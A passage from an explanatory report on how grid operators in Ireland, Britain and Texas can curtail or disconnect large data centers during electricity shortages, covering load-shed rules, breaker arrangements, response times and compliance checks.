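Each data center has its own limit. EirGrid had considered letting companies pool the limits of several sites, but the final decision didn't include this, so Amazon, for example, couldn't draw more power at one campus by drawing less at another. The law firm Arthur Cox calls it unusual for a rule to affect customers' rights under existing connection agreements in this way. Ireland lowered existing customers' maximum draw by changing its grid code, whereas PJM had to design new services for customers to sign up to.

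### What EU law leaves to each country

Ireland's plan adds detail to a framework set by EU law. The network code on emergency and restoration, Commission Regulation 2017/2196, requires each transmission operator to design a "system defence plan" to stop a disturbance from spreading. The operator must consult distribution companies, large users, the national regulator and neighboring operators.

Part of the plan works automatically. European grids run at 50 Hz, and in continental Europe relays must start disconnecting customers when the frequency falls to 49 Hz, beginning with 5% of national load. By 48 Hz they must have disconnected about 45%. The relays disconnect whole circuits without warning.

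For manual cuts, the transmission operator decides how many megawatts to disconnect. It can disconnect load itself or give each distribution company an amount, which the company must cut without undue delay. The code sets no minimum notice for the customers who lose power.

It also gives little guidance on who should be spared. It defines a "high priority significant grid user" as one to whom special conditions for disconnection and reconnection apply, which is close to circular. The operator submits a list of these users, or the principles for choosing them, to the national regulator for approval, unless national law already settles this. A separate EU regulation on preparing for electricity crises, 2019/941, requires governments to specify which kinds of customers get special protection and to justify the choice by public safety and personal security. A hospital easily meets that test.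 A data center that hosts an emergency call system might too, but one that trains AI models would have a much weaker case.

In practice, an operator could single out one data center. The EU's connection code for large customers, Regulation 2016/1388, requires new sites on the transmission system to be capable of remote disconnection, much as ERCOT's rule on breakers does. The main restraint is the legal requirement, noted by Arthur Cox, that operators and regulators apply the EU's rules on connection and system operation proportionately and without discrimination. Ireland can defend cutting all its largest customers first because size and backup generation are objective differences. Always cutting the same one of three similar data centers would be harder to defend.

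EU countries also had until January 17, 2025, to provide for flexible connections, the European counterpart of non-firm service. Ireland missed that deadline. In December 2025, Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* reported that the CRU would develop a framework "in due course".

### Britain's rota

Operating Code 6, the demand control section of Britain's Grid Code, lets the National Energy System Operator (NESO) order cuts in a sudden shortage without asking ministers. NESO tells the distribution companies how much demand to shed, and they choose the circuits. Relays also disconnect demand automatically if frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, as they did on August 9, 2019, when about a million customers lost power.

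NESO explained in a proposal to change the code that when cuts went beyond 20% of demand, up to 40%, distribution companies had to act too quickly to spare hospitals and other critical sites, even where the wiring allowed it. Utility Week reported that the energy regulator, Ofgem, had approved the change, so companies may now exempt protected sites from cuts in this range. NESO's *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023) includes a related proposal that would also allow, but not require, companies to use the list of protected sites in demand control.

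When NESO has more warning, it can use a rota of outages. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), revised in April, describes two versions. With at least eight hours' warning of a short-lived shortage, NESO and the network companies can start rotating outages under their existing powers. For a shortage lasting days or weeks, ministers take over and can direct network companies under the Electricity Act 1989 by an administrative decision alone. The Energy Act 1976 gives ministers wider powers, but to use them fully they first need an Order in Council, a formal order that the King makes on their advice.

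The rota divides the customers on each distribution network into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and disconnects them in turn for about three hours at a time. In a shortage of 20%, four blocks would be off at once, so each customer would lose power for a little over five hours a day on average. NESO sends out the detailed schedule by 5:30 p.m. for the day starting at 12:30 a.m., so the first block gets about seven hours' notice if the schedule is published promptly.

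The code requires equal treatment of all unprotected customers as far as practicable, including those connected directly to the transmission system, so a data center's size does not affect its turn to be disconnected. This works poorly for very large sites, because a 260 MW data center would be bigger than a whole block on any network with less than 5,200 MW of demand.

The Energy Act 1976 gives ministers a more selective power. They can order industry and commerce to cut consumption by a set percentage, and can exempt any premises they choose. According to the code, such limits are impractical to enforce on households, so an order would fall on data centers and other businesses while homes kept their supply. Ministers could also require electricity suppliers to identify the biggest users, to check that those users were complying.

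Ministers might be able to go further and name a single site. An older edition of the emergency code, NESO's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code 2014*, included a procedure for sending statutory directions to individual customers on a list. The Electricity Act also lets ministers require a network company to take a specific action to mitigate an emergency, which could include disconnecting one data center. The current code has no procedure for this, so it would be unusual.

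### Protected status for British data centers

The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This does not by itself protect them from rota disconnections, because the emergency code has its own tests for which sites stay connected and does not mention the designation.

The code lists data centers "vital to the operation of Essential Services" among the sites that can apply. An applicant needs a letter of sponsorship from the science and technology department. It must also show that it has no standby generation and can't install any, or that it can't keep its essential services going on standby power alone. Finally, it needs a dedicated circuit, or a shared one where sparing the site from disconnection would also spare few other customers.

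A big data center usually passes the last test, since it has its own high-voltage connection. But a typical cloud site fails the generator test because it has enough backup to run everything, so it wouldn't qualify for protection, however important its work. An AI training site without backup might pass, but it would struggle to show that hospitals or payment systems depend on it. That seems the right result, because protection goes to places that would fail if disconnected. But it assumes that the generators start and that fuel keeps arriving, which would be hard to sustain through a disconnection rota lasting several weeks.

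During a rota, a protected site must still cut its consumption to what the protected function needs, as far as practicable, and keep records in case the government asks for them. A data center that hosted an ambulance dispatch system alongside a video service would be expected to keep only the dispatch system running on grid power, unless it had agreed an exemption in advance.

Britain could follow Ireland and settle more of this when a site connects, but its changes to data centers' connection agreements have so far dealt with the connection queue. Ofgem's *Ancillary Document 3 draft direction to electricity distribution licensees* (2026), from July, would have distribution companies ask customers whether they are data centers and add progress milestones to the agreements of those that are. The milestones are aimed at speculative projects that hold places in the queue, and they don't give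 NESO any new power to curtail a site once it is running.

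## Cutting one site without cutting its neighbors

Texas utilities rotate outages, as British ones do, but each Texas utility runs its own rotation, with no common statewide schedule. Rotation switches off local circuits that each serve many customers. Disconnecting a single data center instead depends on how the site is wired and whether control room staff know which breaker feeds it.

### How a utility picks its circuits

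ERCOT's *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024) explains that each transmission operator works out its share of a load-shed order from a table of the previous year's peak demand. Summer and winter have separate tables. The latest summer table took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ERCOT's *Posting of Summer Load Shed Tables* (2026).

The operator and the local utilities under it cut enough feeders to reach that share, then restore them and cut others. Smaller operators aim to switch feeders after 10 to 30 minutes, and larger ones after an hour or more. No rule sets a maximum, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas found that some large operators had targets of up to several hours.

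Utilities keep many circuits out of rotating outages. At many operators, 20% to 30% of the load is on circuits with a hospital, police station, gas compressor or other critical customer. At least another 25% has to stay available for the relays that cut load when frequency falls. Dense downtown districts draw on several overlapping feeders, so a utility can't black them out one feeder at a time. Utilities also prefer to spare industrial sites on the transmission system, and these sites can make up 10% to 20% of a larger operator's load.

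The remainder is the pool for rotation. In ERCOT's 2021 survey of the operators, it came to 26,323 MW on a winter day with 75,000 MW of demand. Dividing the order by the pool gives the fraction of time that an average circuit spends without power. For a 5,000 MW order, that is 19%, or 30 minutes off in every two hours and 40 minutes. For 20,000 MW, it is 76%, so a circuit that goes off for 30 minutes gets less than 10 minutes of power before its next turn. Switching that fast would be hard because a circuit draws a brief surge when its power returns, and the surge can trip the breaker again.

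ERCOT can't see which feeders lose power, has no authority over the choice, and does not oversee the utilities' outage plans. The Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* requires utilities to file those plans in advance and lets the commission examine afterwards whether they followed them. A utility that singled out one data center, contrary to its plan, might have to explain why.

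Some utilities publish the order in which they intend to cut off customers. Texas Co-op Power's *Load-Shed Procedures* gives the order for Big Country Electric Cooperative: street lighting, oil fields and irrigation, schools and churches, industrial sites such as cotton gins, businesses, homes, and finally medical accounts and other critical customers. A data center would presumably count as industrial or commercial and lose power before any household. But a rural feeder may well serve a gin, a shop and a dozen farmhouses. Opening its breaker cuts off all of them, so the cooperative can't follow its list among customers who share a feeder.

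### A 5,000 MW order

The table divides a 5,000 MW order among five of the operators. The Public Utility Commission of Texas published the 2021 shares. *VECL's effect on Load Shed Tables Study* (Navarro Catalan, 2024), an ERCOT study, estimated the 2025 figures from planning data.

| Operator | 2021 share | Its part of 5,000 MW | 2025 share (estimate) | Its part of 5,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
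| Oncor | 35.47% | 1,774 MW | 36.06% | 1,803 MW |
| CenterPoint | 25.89% | 1,295 MW | 19.54% | 977 MW |
| CPS Energy (San Antonio) | 6.44% | 322 MW | 6.90% | 345 MW |
| Austin Energy | 3.54% | 177 MW | 3.43% | 172 MW |
| Golden Spread Electric Cooperative | 0.36% | 18 MW | 0.46% | 23 MW |

Disconnecting a 260 MW data center would meet a useful fraction of CenterPoint's load-shed obligation. It would exceed Austin Energy's entire obligation by 83 MW, based on the 2021 share, so the city could disconnect that one site and leave every home on. On the 2025 estimates, the same is true of 15 of the 20 operators.

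ERCOT could in principle offset the excess by restoring customers elsewhere. A utility might also cut only part of a site. For example, if a ring-bus substation feeds four transformers of 65 MW each, the utility could disconnect three of them and reduce the site's draw by 195 MW. The customer would need to help, because equipment inside the site might otherwise switch the whole load onto the fourth transformer.

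A data center also raises its utility's share of any load-shedding order. Adding 260 MW to Austin's 2025 peak would raise the city's share from 3.43% to about 3.75%, or 16 MW more under an order to shed 5,000 MW. If the utility never cuts the data center, its other customers have to give up that extra 16 MW, enough to power about 4,000 homes.

The effect is much larger for a small cooperative. Golden Spread told ERCOT that it expected 7,600 MW of large flexible loads, such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines, within four years. Navarro Catalan calculated that counting these loads would make the cooperative's share of an ordered cut 3.75% by 2028, instead of 0.38%. If ERCOT ordered a 5,000 MW cut, Golden Spread would have to shed 188 MW rather than 19 MW. Its ordinary customers would have a peak of only about 830 MW, so if the large sites had already shut down voluntarily, the cooperative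 would have to black out more than a fifth of the remaining load.

A proposed change to ERCOT's rules, which an ERCOT subcommittee endorsed in May 2025, would prevent this by leaving customers who volunteer for early curtailment out of the shares. These customers would cut their use when reserves fell below 3,100 MW, well before firm load shed, according to ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026). As of June 2026, ERCOT had not implemented the category. The commission dealt with the same problem by special order in the Goodnight Wind case.

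### Why rotation failed in February 2021

In the early hours of February 15, 2021, with much of the state's generation frozen or short of gas, ERCOT began the largest firm load shed any US grid operator has ordered. It peaked at 20,000 MW, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), and lasted 70.5 hours, according to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died during the storm, most from causes connected to the outages, including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

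Utilities had planned for far smaller cuts, and the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* quotes a target of 15 to 30 minutes per outage. At its height, the order to cut power covered 28% of ERCOT's peak load, and the utilities also had to reserve 25% for the automatic relays. Together these took up more than half the load, before any hospitals were exempted. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), operators eventually cut circuits they had reserved for the relays. That left less load to disconnect automatically if frequency had collapsed.

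In Austin, for example, ERCOT ordered the city's utility to shed 158 MW in the 2011 emergency, which lasted six hours. In 2021 the order was for more than 700 MW and lasted three days, the utility's general manager, Jackie Sargent, told a city council committee, according to the Austin Monitor. That matches the table, since 3.54% of 20,000 MW is 708 MW. The utility turned off about 200,000 customers at around 2 a.m. and told them it was a rolling blackout, the Monitor reported. Later that day, Sargent said the same customers might have no power until Tuesday. The only circuits left to swap in served hospitals and emergency services.

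Disconnecting a 260 MW data center on its own breaker would have covered more than a third of Austin's order, although the data center's demand would also have made the order somewhat bigger. The utility could then have started to rotate outages. The statewide gain would have been modest, since cutting off all of the roughly 3,400 MW of data centers now in Texas would cover 17% of a 20,000 MW order.

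The critical-load lists also failed. They omitted most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed, so utilities cut power to some of the equipment that supplied fuel to power plants. Power loss accounted for 23.5% of the fall in gas production, but FERC and NERC couldn't determine how much of that was due to the utilities' cuts rather than to lines the storm had brought down. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel trouble, 60% had it before the load shed began, so the cuts probably worsened a fuel shortage that had already started.

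Texas has since required gas companies to register critical sites. In December 2021, the commission also approved a rule that lets utilities rotate some relay circuits if they keep the required 25% in reserve. On the 75,000 MW winter day in ERCOT's survey, this would add 3,716 MW to the rotation pool, bringing it to about 30,000 MW. A 20,000 MW order would still keep the average circuit off two-thirds of the time. Austin Energy warns customers that it may be unable to rotate outages in an extreme emergency, or to tell them when they will lose power and for how long.

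### Which sites can be cut off alone

A utility can disconnect one site without cutting power to its neighbors if some set of breakers feeds only that site. The table lists the common arrangements.

| How the site gets its power | What the utility opens | Who else loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Its own substation, with breakers that isolate it from the line | The substation breakers | Nobody |
| Its own substation, on a line with breakers only at the ends | The breakers at both ends | Everyone else on that stretch of line |
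| Several supply points | The breakers at every one of them | Nobody, if each serves only this site |
| A local feeder shared with others | The feeder breaker, or a switch at the site if there is one | Everyone on the feeder, or nobody if the utility uses the switch |
| A downtown network | Several feeders together | The whole district |
| A shared connection with a power plant | The breaker on the data center's branch | Nobody, but the plant may have to stop |

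Most of the very large campuses belong in the first row. ERCOT's rule on remotely controlled breakers puts new large sites in Texas there, and they are the easiest customers on the grid to disconnect individually. Older sites may be in the second row. Disconnecting one could also cut power to a factory or a town's substation on the same line, and the line would stop carrying power for everybody else.

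A site with several supply points is more reliable but harder to disconnect. If the operator opens one line and misses another, automatic switches inside the site may shift the load to the remaining line. The grid then gets little relief, and that line may overload.

Smaller data centers, including many server rooms in office buildings, are on local feeders. Some have their own feeder and are as easy to cut off as a big campus. To cut off the others, the utility has to black out their neighbors too or send someone to open a switch at the property. A data center that shares a feeder with a hospital will usually stay on because the utility avoids cutting that feeder. Such cases are probably common, since participants in ERCOT's load-shed exercises said a high percentage of their feeders had at least a few critical customers.

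Texas requires a separate breaker for a data center behind a power plant's meter, so the data center can be disconnected while the generators stay connected. This helps only if the plant is allowed to export power to the grid. Some plants are not, and they rely on automatic schemes to prevent exports. If the data center shuts down, such a plant has nowhere to send its electricity and must shut down too. The grid then gains only the power that the data center had been drawing from the grid.

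A dedicated breaker is most useful when a single line or transformer has a problem. Opening one data center's breakers might then avoid cutting power to a whole suburb. The load-shed table doesn't apply in such a local emergency. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, cuts made for a local emergency neither count toward an operator's share nor are limited by it.

### Matching a breaker to a site

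An operator ordered to disconnect a particular data center has to find the on-screen switch that matches its name or address. The utility's wiring diagrams show which switch serves the site, but they can be wrong. Engineers change designs during construction, campuses grow, and a label in the SCADA system may point to a breaker that someone has since moved or renumbered. The operator could then black out another customer by mistake.

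In its May 2026 alert, NERC asks utilities to catch such errors before a site starts drawing power. They should test the breakers and the SCADA points, which normally means sending a command from the control room while someone at the substation confirms that the right equipment moved. Once the site has power, the utility and the customer should check that they hold the same diagrams, equipment ratings and SCADA data. These checks are sensible, but the alert is advisory, and it covers the commissioning of sites, with some steps to repeat after a significant change. A data center that opened in 2019 and hasn't changed since could easily go without these checks.

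PJM's registry helps earlier in the process by defining what counts as one site. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM adds up a site's demand across all its delivery points within a one-mile radius and applies the 50 MW threshold to the total. Two 30 MW buildings on one campus with separate connections therefore count as a single 60 MW load. Without such a rule, each might look like an ordinary mid-sized customer, and an operator might open the breakers for only one.

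PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026), the June proposal that led to the registry, called for a public list with mandatory registration. Even if a utility knows a site's location and size, it still needs its own diagrams to switch the site off.

Operators also need to know whether a site is on the critical list. In 2024, ERCOT wrote that it did not know where critical customers were and had no part in listing them. Yet the Texas Utilities Code requires the commission to make utilities submit their critical customers or circuits to both the commission and ERCOT. ERCOT may well have the filings but not have mapped them for its operators. Either way, it isn't in a position to warn a utility that the data center being cut runs an emergency call system.

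Customers have to ask to be on the list. At Big Country, a facility's operator has to explain what vital service it provides and how much backup power it has. Gas companies must also give their facilities' latitude and longitude, how long their backup generation lasts and how many hours they need to restart after an outage. The same questions would suit data centers. A cloud data center that hosts a county's ambulance dispatch might not be on the list because its owner never applied or doesn't know what its tenants run. Being listed doesn't guarantee power, since utilities may cut critical circuits when they run out of others.

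### One building, many companies

The utility knows who pays the bill, which may not be the company whose computers are inside. In a shared building, a landlord buys the power and dozens of tenants may use it. If the utility opens the breaker, it cuts off all of them. To shut down only one tenant, someone has to switch off that tenant's racks from inside, where the utility has no control.

NERC's alert advises utilities to ask whether a site will do AI training, inference (running finished models for users), cryptocurrency mining or conventional computing and storage, with percentages if it will do several. The answers would help a control room judge whether a site can pause with little disruption. But they are meant to help planners model the grid, so they may never reach the control room, and they don't include the tenants' names.

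A cloud provider that loses one building may also shift its customers' work to servers elsewhere, which will draw more power if they were idle. Suppose a provider loses a 260 MW site in Austin and moves enough work to Dallas to add 60 MW there. Austin Energy has met its share in full, but load on the Texas grid has fallen by only 200 MW. If the work moves to Virginia instead, Texas gets the full 260 MW reduction and PJM has to supply the additional power.

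## How long a cut takes, from the order to zero draw

A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second. Almost all the time it takes to get a data center off the grid goes to people recognizing a shortage, deciding on a cut, passing on the order and waiting for a response. The table compares the four main routes, using Texas timings.

| Route | Who acts | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic relay | Nobody | Up to 0.67 seconds once frequency reaches the relay's setting |
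| Breaker opened through SCADA | Utility control room | Seconds after the operator sends the command |
| Instruction by phone or electronic message | The site's staff or software | 10 to 30 minutes after the instruction |
| Scheduled reduction | The site's staff or software | At least 24 hours after the notice |

ERCOT's August operating guide (2026) sets the relay times and several of the 10- and 30-minute limits. The SCADA figure is an estimate because the federal emergency standard gives no number. NERC's *EOP-011-3* (2022), a draft of that standard, requires only that utilities be able to shed load in "a timeframe adequate for mitigating the Emergency".

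### Relays that act without an order

In Texas, the main relays that cut load when frequency falls may wait up to 30 cycles of the alternating current, or half a second, to check that the drop is real. The relay and breaker then have 10 more cycles to cut the load.

Some customers that ERCOT pays as fast reserves must deliver their full reduction within 15 cycles, a quarter of a second, after frequency reaches 59.85 Hz. That limit includes the time the breaker takes to open, so the hardware accounts for little of the delay in slower methods of cutting load.

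A second set of relays responds when frequency stays low without collapsing. If it remains at 59.5 Hz, the relays cut 1.5% of a utility area's load after 90 seconds, 3% after 120 seconds and 4.5% after 150 seconds.

Relays cut power fastest, but an operator can't use them to disconnect a particular data center on request. They respond only to frequency and cut off whatever is on the circuits where the utility installed them.

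### From the shortage to the open breaker

Deciding that there is an emergency can take longer than everything that follows. The procedure ERCOT's shift supervisors have used since September 1 (ERCOT, 2026) lets them declare Level 3 when frequency has averaged below 59.91 Hz for 20 consecutive minutes, and requires them to declare it after 25. They may declare it immediately if frequency settles below 59.8 Hz, and must do so if it settles below 59.5 Hz. If reserves are short, they have to judge whether reserves will recover within 30 minutes. Supervisors make the declaration themselves, using readings and forecasts from computers.

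Before ordering firm load shed, the staff check that they have called on all the paid reductions. They then order the cut in blocks of 100 MW. Austin Energy's share of one block would be about 3.5 MW, so the city would have no reason to disconnect a 260 MW data center to meet a small first order.

The order goes out by voice on a hotline to the transmission operators. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) gives its operators authority to direct the physical operation of the grid, including individual circuit breakers, and contains scripts for switching particular equipment. The ERCOT operator gives the instruction, the utility's operator repeats it, and the ERCOT operator confirms the repetition is correct. The scripts end with a request to tell ERCOT when the task is complete. All this probably takes a minute or two, which is reasonable because it helps prevent operators from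 opening the wrong breaker.

Hartmann and Badri (2026) told an ERCOT board committee in *New Market Facing Functionalities* that the number of calls can overwhelm operators in an emergency. ERCOT is testing a messaging tool that would send a load-shed order to every utility at once, with a visual and audible alert that continues until the utility acknowledges it. ERCOT plans to run the tool alongside the hotline in early 2027 and put it into full use in the second quarter, if the necessary rule change passes.

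A utility operator finds the breaker on the screen, sends the command to open it and waits for confirmation that it has opened. If the utility has identified the breaker in advance, the site could be disconnected within a few minutes of ERCOT's call. Conferring with the customer, which Senate Bill 6 requires for new sites where feasible, may add a few more minutes.

ERCOT can also order a single site to lower its load without a statewide shortage, but only for a narrow technical problem. If its studies show that one likely failure would overload equipment inside a customer's private network, the operator calls the customer or the firm that represents it to check that there is a plan. If there is none, the operator may order the customer by voice to lower its load.

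### The 30-minute instruction

Data centers that share a meter with an existing power plant get a different kind of order under the conditions Texas regulators attach to their approval. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) describes three messages. The first warns the site and the plant that they may have to act. The second instructs the site to reduce its draw or switch to backup generation and gives the site and the plant 30 minutes to return the plant's full output to the grid. The third lets them resume normal operation.

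ERCOT has built software, called the Large Load Curtailment Manager, to send the instruction. According to Hartmann and Badri, the operator selects a group of sites and enters the number of megawatts, the lead time and the end time. The software can then pick sites from the group at random and send each one an electronic instruction. Random selection protects operators from accusations of favoritism, but it doesn't help someone who wants to shut off a particular site. At first the software covered only co-located sites. ERCOT planned to add voluntary early curtailment, orders under section 202(c) and sites with large backup generators later in 2026.

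Under the September procedure, the instruction comes at Level 2, which may be too late. If frequency is the trigger, ERCOT can declare Level 2 after 15 minutes below 59.91 Hz and must declare Level 3 after 25. A data center instructed at the start of Level 2 would still have 20 minutes to comply when utilities began cutting off homes. The same could happen if falling reserves are the trigger, since the failure of one large power plant might take them from 2,000 MW to below 1,500 MW almost at once.

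ERCOT's early warning reduces this problem by giving staff time to prepare, and the new software forecasts reserves so operators can see a shortage coming. It would help more to send the instruction itself before Level 2 whenever the forecast is bad enough. The details may still change, since the deployment mechanics were a proposal for discussion in September, according to ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026).

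A site that ramps down steadily from 260 MW to zero in 30 minutes reduces its load by about 8.7 MW a minute. It draws 130 MW on average during the ramp, so it uses 65 megawatt-hours (MWh) after the instruction arrives, as much as it would use in 15 minutes at full power. The table compares this ramp with the faster ones other grid operators are considering.

| Time from 260 MW to zero | Rate | Energy used on the way down |
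|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, the Texas co-location limit | 8.7 MW a minute | 65 MWh |
| 13 minutes, at the Southwest Power Pool's normal maximum rate | 20 MW a minute | 28 MWh |
| 5 minutes, as PJM has proposed | 52 MW a minute | 11 MWh |

The Texas condition sets a deadline but doesn't require a gradual reduction. A site could stay at full power for 29 minutes and then drop to zero in the last one, using about 128 MWh and disturbing the grid much more. A larger site has to shed more power in the same time. In May 2026, the Texas commission approved a 760 MW data center beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County, with the same 30-minute limit. At a steady rate, that site would shed about 25 MW a minute and use 190 MWh before reaching zero.

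Thirty minutes is slow by the standards of ERCOT's paid services. Customers that provide fast reserves must deliver their reduction within 10 minutes of a spoken instruction. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) describes another paid service, for emergencies, that lets customers choose between a 10-minute and a 30-minute response. But customers in these services volunteered, and many have offered only load that is easy to stop.

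### Trials of software that lowers a site's draw

Several companies have tested software that reduces the power used by AI computing without stopping the computing. None of the trials below cut a whole data center's power draw to zero.

| Trial | Equipment | Reduction | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2025 | 256 GPUs | 25% | 15-minute ramp | 3 hours |
| London, 2025 | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | 30%, then 40% in other tests | 40 seconds; about a minute | 10% to 40% held for 2 to 10 hours in separate tests |
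| CPower, 2026 | A cluster of servers | Up to 75% | Signal cycle under 20 milliseconds | Not stated |
| *GridPilot*, 2026 | 3 GPUs | To a new power target | 97 milliseconds | Not a test of duration |

The Phoenix trial used software from the company Emerald AI on a cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in an Oracle data center. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports two events in May 2025, timed to the peak demand of two local utilities. The software sorted jobs by how much delay their users would accept. It left alone the jobs with the least tolerance for delay and cut power use by limiting the power of some chips, pausing jobs or giving them fewer chips. When an event ended, it restored power gradually so that the cluster didn't draw more than it had before the event.

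The cluster was tiny compared with large data centers. At the chips' typical rating of 400 watts each, its 256 chips draw about 102 kilowatts (kW), so a 25% cut lowers demand by roughly 26 kW. It would take about 10,000 such cuts to equal one 260 MW data center going to zero. Colangelo and colleagues also measured power at the chips, so their figures leave out cooling and other equipment that a utility's meter would count.

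*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder trial in London. Over five days, the utility National Grid and EPRI, a nonprofit electricity research institute, sent a cluster 22 power events. Some came without warning, and the software had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish. One event replayed the British grid failure of August 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. The paper reports that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. The researchers also checked the chip readings against meters on the server racks. EPRI (2026) dates the tests to December 2025.

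Staff at Emerald AI, which sells the software, led both papers, but the utilities and EPRI set the tests. The results are good evidence that software can quickly cut part of a cluster's power draw when the cluster has a suitable mix of jobs. A 260 MW site that matched the London figures would shed 78 MW in 40 seconds and still draw 182 MW. A site that mostly handles users' questions in real time would have fewer jobs to delay.

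Williams and colleagues also shifted 10% of a Virginia cluster's live traffic to Illinois during a winter peak. This can relieve overloaded lines in Virginia but does less for a shortage across PJM. PJM's territory includes both northern Virginia and the Chicago area, so the work still uses power on the same grid.

The fastest results come from the smallest or least documented tests. *GridPilot* (2026) changed the power of three older GPUs in 97 milliseconds. CPower (2026), which manages demand reductions for businesses, announced that servers had used up to 75% less power while keeping their work going. It didn't say how many servers were involved, and its figure of 20 milliseconds describes a signal cycle, which may not be the time the power took to fall. At either speed, the computers would respond in less time than the preceding phone call takes.

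A bigger test may come in Manassas, Virginia, where a data center under construction will include this flexibility at commercial scale. EPRI (2026) listed it in February among nine demonstration sites. Even that test may not show how a large campus behaves when it has to cut its draw to zero. Crusoe told Texas regulators that 30 minutes would be too short for a complete shutdown without damage, and trials that stop at 40% can't show whether that is right, because a complete shutdown also involves cooling, networks and storage.

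### Bitcoin miners in Texas

Bitcoin miners are better suited to complete shutdowns. Their machines make independent guesses, so a machine that stops loses almost no work, and no customer is waiting for an answer. Miners also have a strong reason to stop when electricity costs more than the bitcoin they expect to earn.

ERCOT has asked large customers for voluntary cuts for several years. ERCOT (2022) had shift supervisors use a mass-notification system to tell participants when a request to curtail had ended. Mass messages reach participants quickly, but participants can ignore a request to curtail. The 2026 procedure still lists the voluntary program among the steps to consider before an emergency.

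The public totals are weak evidence of how much miners cut. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reported that ERCOT had approved 6,779 MW of large loads to start up, over 90% of it data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The sites' individual peaks added up to 4,616 MW, but the most they drew at one time was 3,352 MW. The 1,264 MW gap could reflect miners switching off when other sites are busy, or ordinary differences in when sites opened and ran. The figures don't separate miners from data centers, or cuts made because of high prices from cuts that ERCOT requested.

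### When a step fails

A data center can't act on an instruction until someone there receives it. NERC's May 2026 alert advises control rooms to set up direct communication with data centers. The contact must be reachable at night, so a number for the customer's billing office isn't enough. At a co-located site in Texas, the firm that passes on ERCOT's order also needs someone on duty.

Staff may also refuse, or delay while they ask a manager. A 260 MW site that ignores a 30-minute instruction uses 130 MWh by the deadline, twice as much as if it had ramped down steadily to zero. The operator shouldn't wait until the deadline to check. If the draw has barely moved after 10 minutes, the operator can call again and have the utility prepare to open the breaker. A site that is saving its work before a late, rapid shutdown might look the same on the meter, so it's worth calling before disconnecting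 it.

NERC also advises planners to collect each site's expected maximum ramp rate, up and down, in megawatts a minute. An operator could use that figure to tell whether a site that is slow to start cutting still has time to finish. A 260 MW site that can ramp down by at most 20 MW a minute has to start by minute 17 to reach zero by minute 30.

Remote switching can fail because the equipment is faulty or because nobody tested the connection after installing it. The operator may then be able to open another breaker farther up the line, but this would also cut off other customers. Otherwise, a technician has to go to the substation and operate the breaker there. If the nearest crew is 30 miles away, the drive takes at least half an hour, and if a storm caused the shortage, it may also have closed the road.

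A compromised control system is more dangerous than a broken one because an intruder could block the command, open breakers without authorization, or make the screen show an open breaker while the site keeps drawing power. The operator should then rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the same system, such as the flow measured at the other end of the line or a phone call from someone at the switch. A field crew can still cut the power with local controls at the substation, but the cut takes as long as the crew needs to get there and operate them. Software that responds automatically to grid signals is another target, because anyone who can forge the signal could reduce the site's power without touching a breaker.

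### Checking that the site has complied

After a utility opens a breaker, it can compare the breaker's position in SCADA with the meter reading, which shows whether current is still flowing. Both readings matter at a site with several supply points. The utility then reports to ERCOT that it has shed the load.

When a customer that provides fast reserves reduces its own draw, ERCOT measures the cut with a method called "meter before/meter after". It averages the site's draw over the five minutes before the instruction and subtracts the draw afterwards. For a spoken instruction, ERCOT times the response from when its operator finishes confirming that the customer repeated the instruction correctly, and it keeps a recording of the call as proof of the time.

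The customer passes if it cuts its load by 95% to 110% of the amount it sold. A 260 MW site that had sold its whole load could pass with a cut of 247 MW and still be drawing 13 MW, which is acceptable for a reserve but would not meet an order to reach zero.

Measuring a cut from the site's draw when the formal instruction arrives can also understate the reduction. Suppose a 260 MW site drops to 100 MW after an early warning, then to zero after the formal instruction arrives 10 minutes later. The method would record a cut of only 100 MW, although the site's draw fell by 260 MW in all. An operator checking a cut to zero should therefore look at what the site still draws as well as the size of the reduction.

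At a co-located site, ERCOT needs a separate reading for the data center because the meter at the grid connection measures only the site's net draw. If the data center cuts 100 MW while the wind farm next to it loses 100 MW of output, that meter's reading doesn't change. Hartmann and Badri describe a control room display that shows each large load's consumption and compares its reduction with the target.

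The site must then stay off until ERCOT releases it. Under the September procedures, ERCOT instructs utilities to restore all firm load before it cancels the order to co-located data centers. Reserves must also be back to at least 2,000 MW. Households therefore get their power back first, even if some lost it while a data center was still ramping down.

### Computers that keep running at zero draw

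A site that draws nothing from the grid may still be running its computers normally on batteries or generators. ERCOT counts a switch to backup power as full compliance with the 30-minute instruction.

Large amounts of data center load have already dropped off the grid without an order. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes a line fault on July 22, 2026, after which numerous sites in Northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 MW from the grid to their backup supplies. In an earlier case, about 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off during a fault. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* reports that the sites' own protection and controls caused that drop, not the utility's switches.

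Backup power determines how much computing continues. A 260 MW site with 130 MW of generators would have to shut down about half its load to reach zero draw, while one with full backup could keep running until its fuel ran out. A training site without backup would stop at once.

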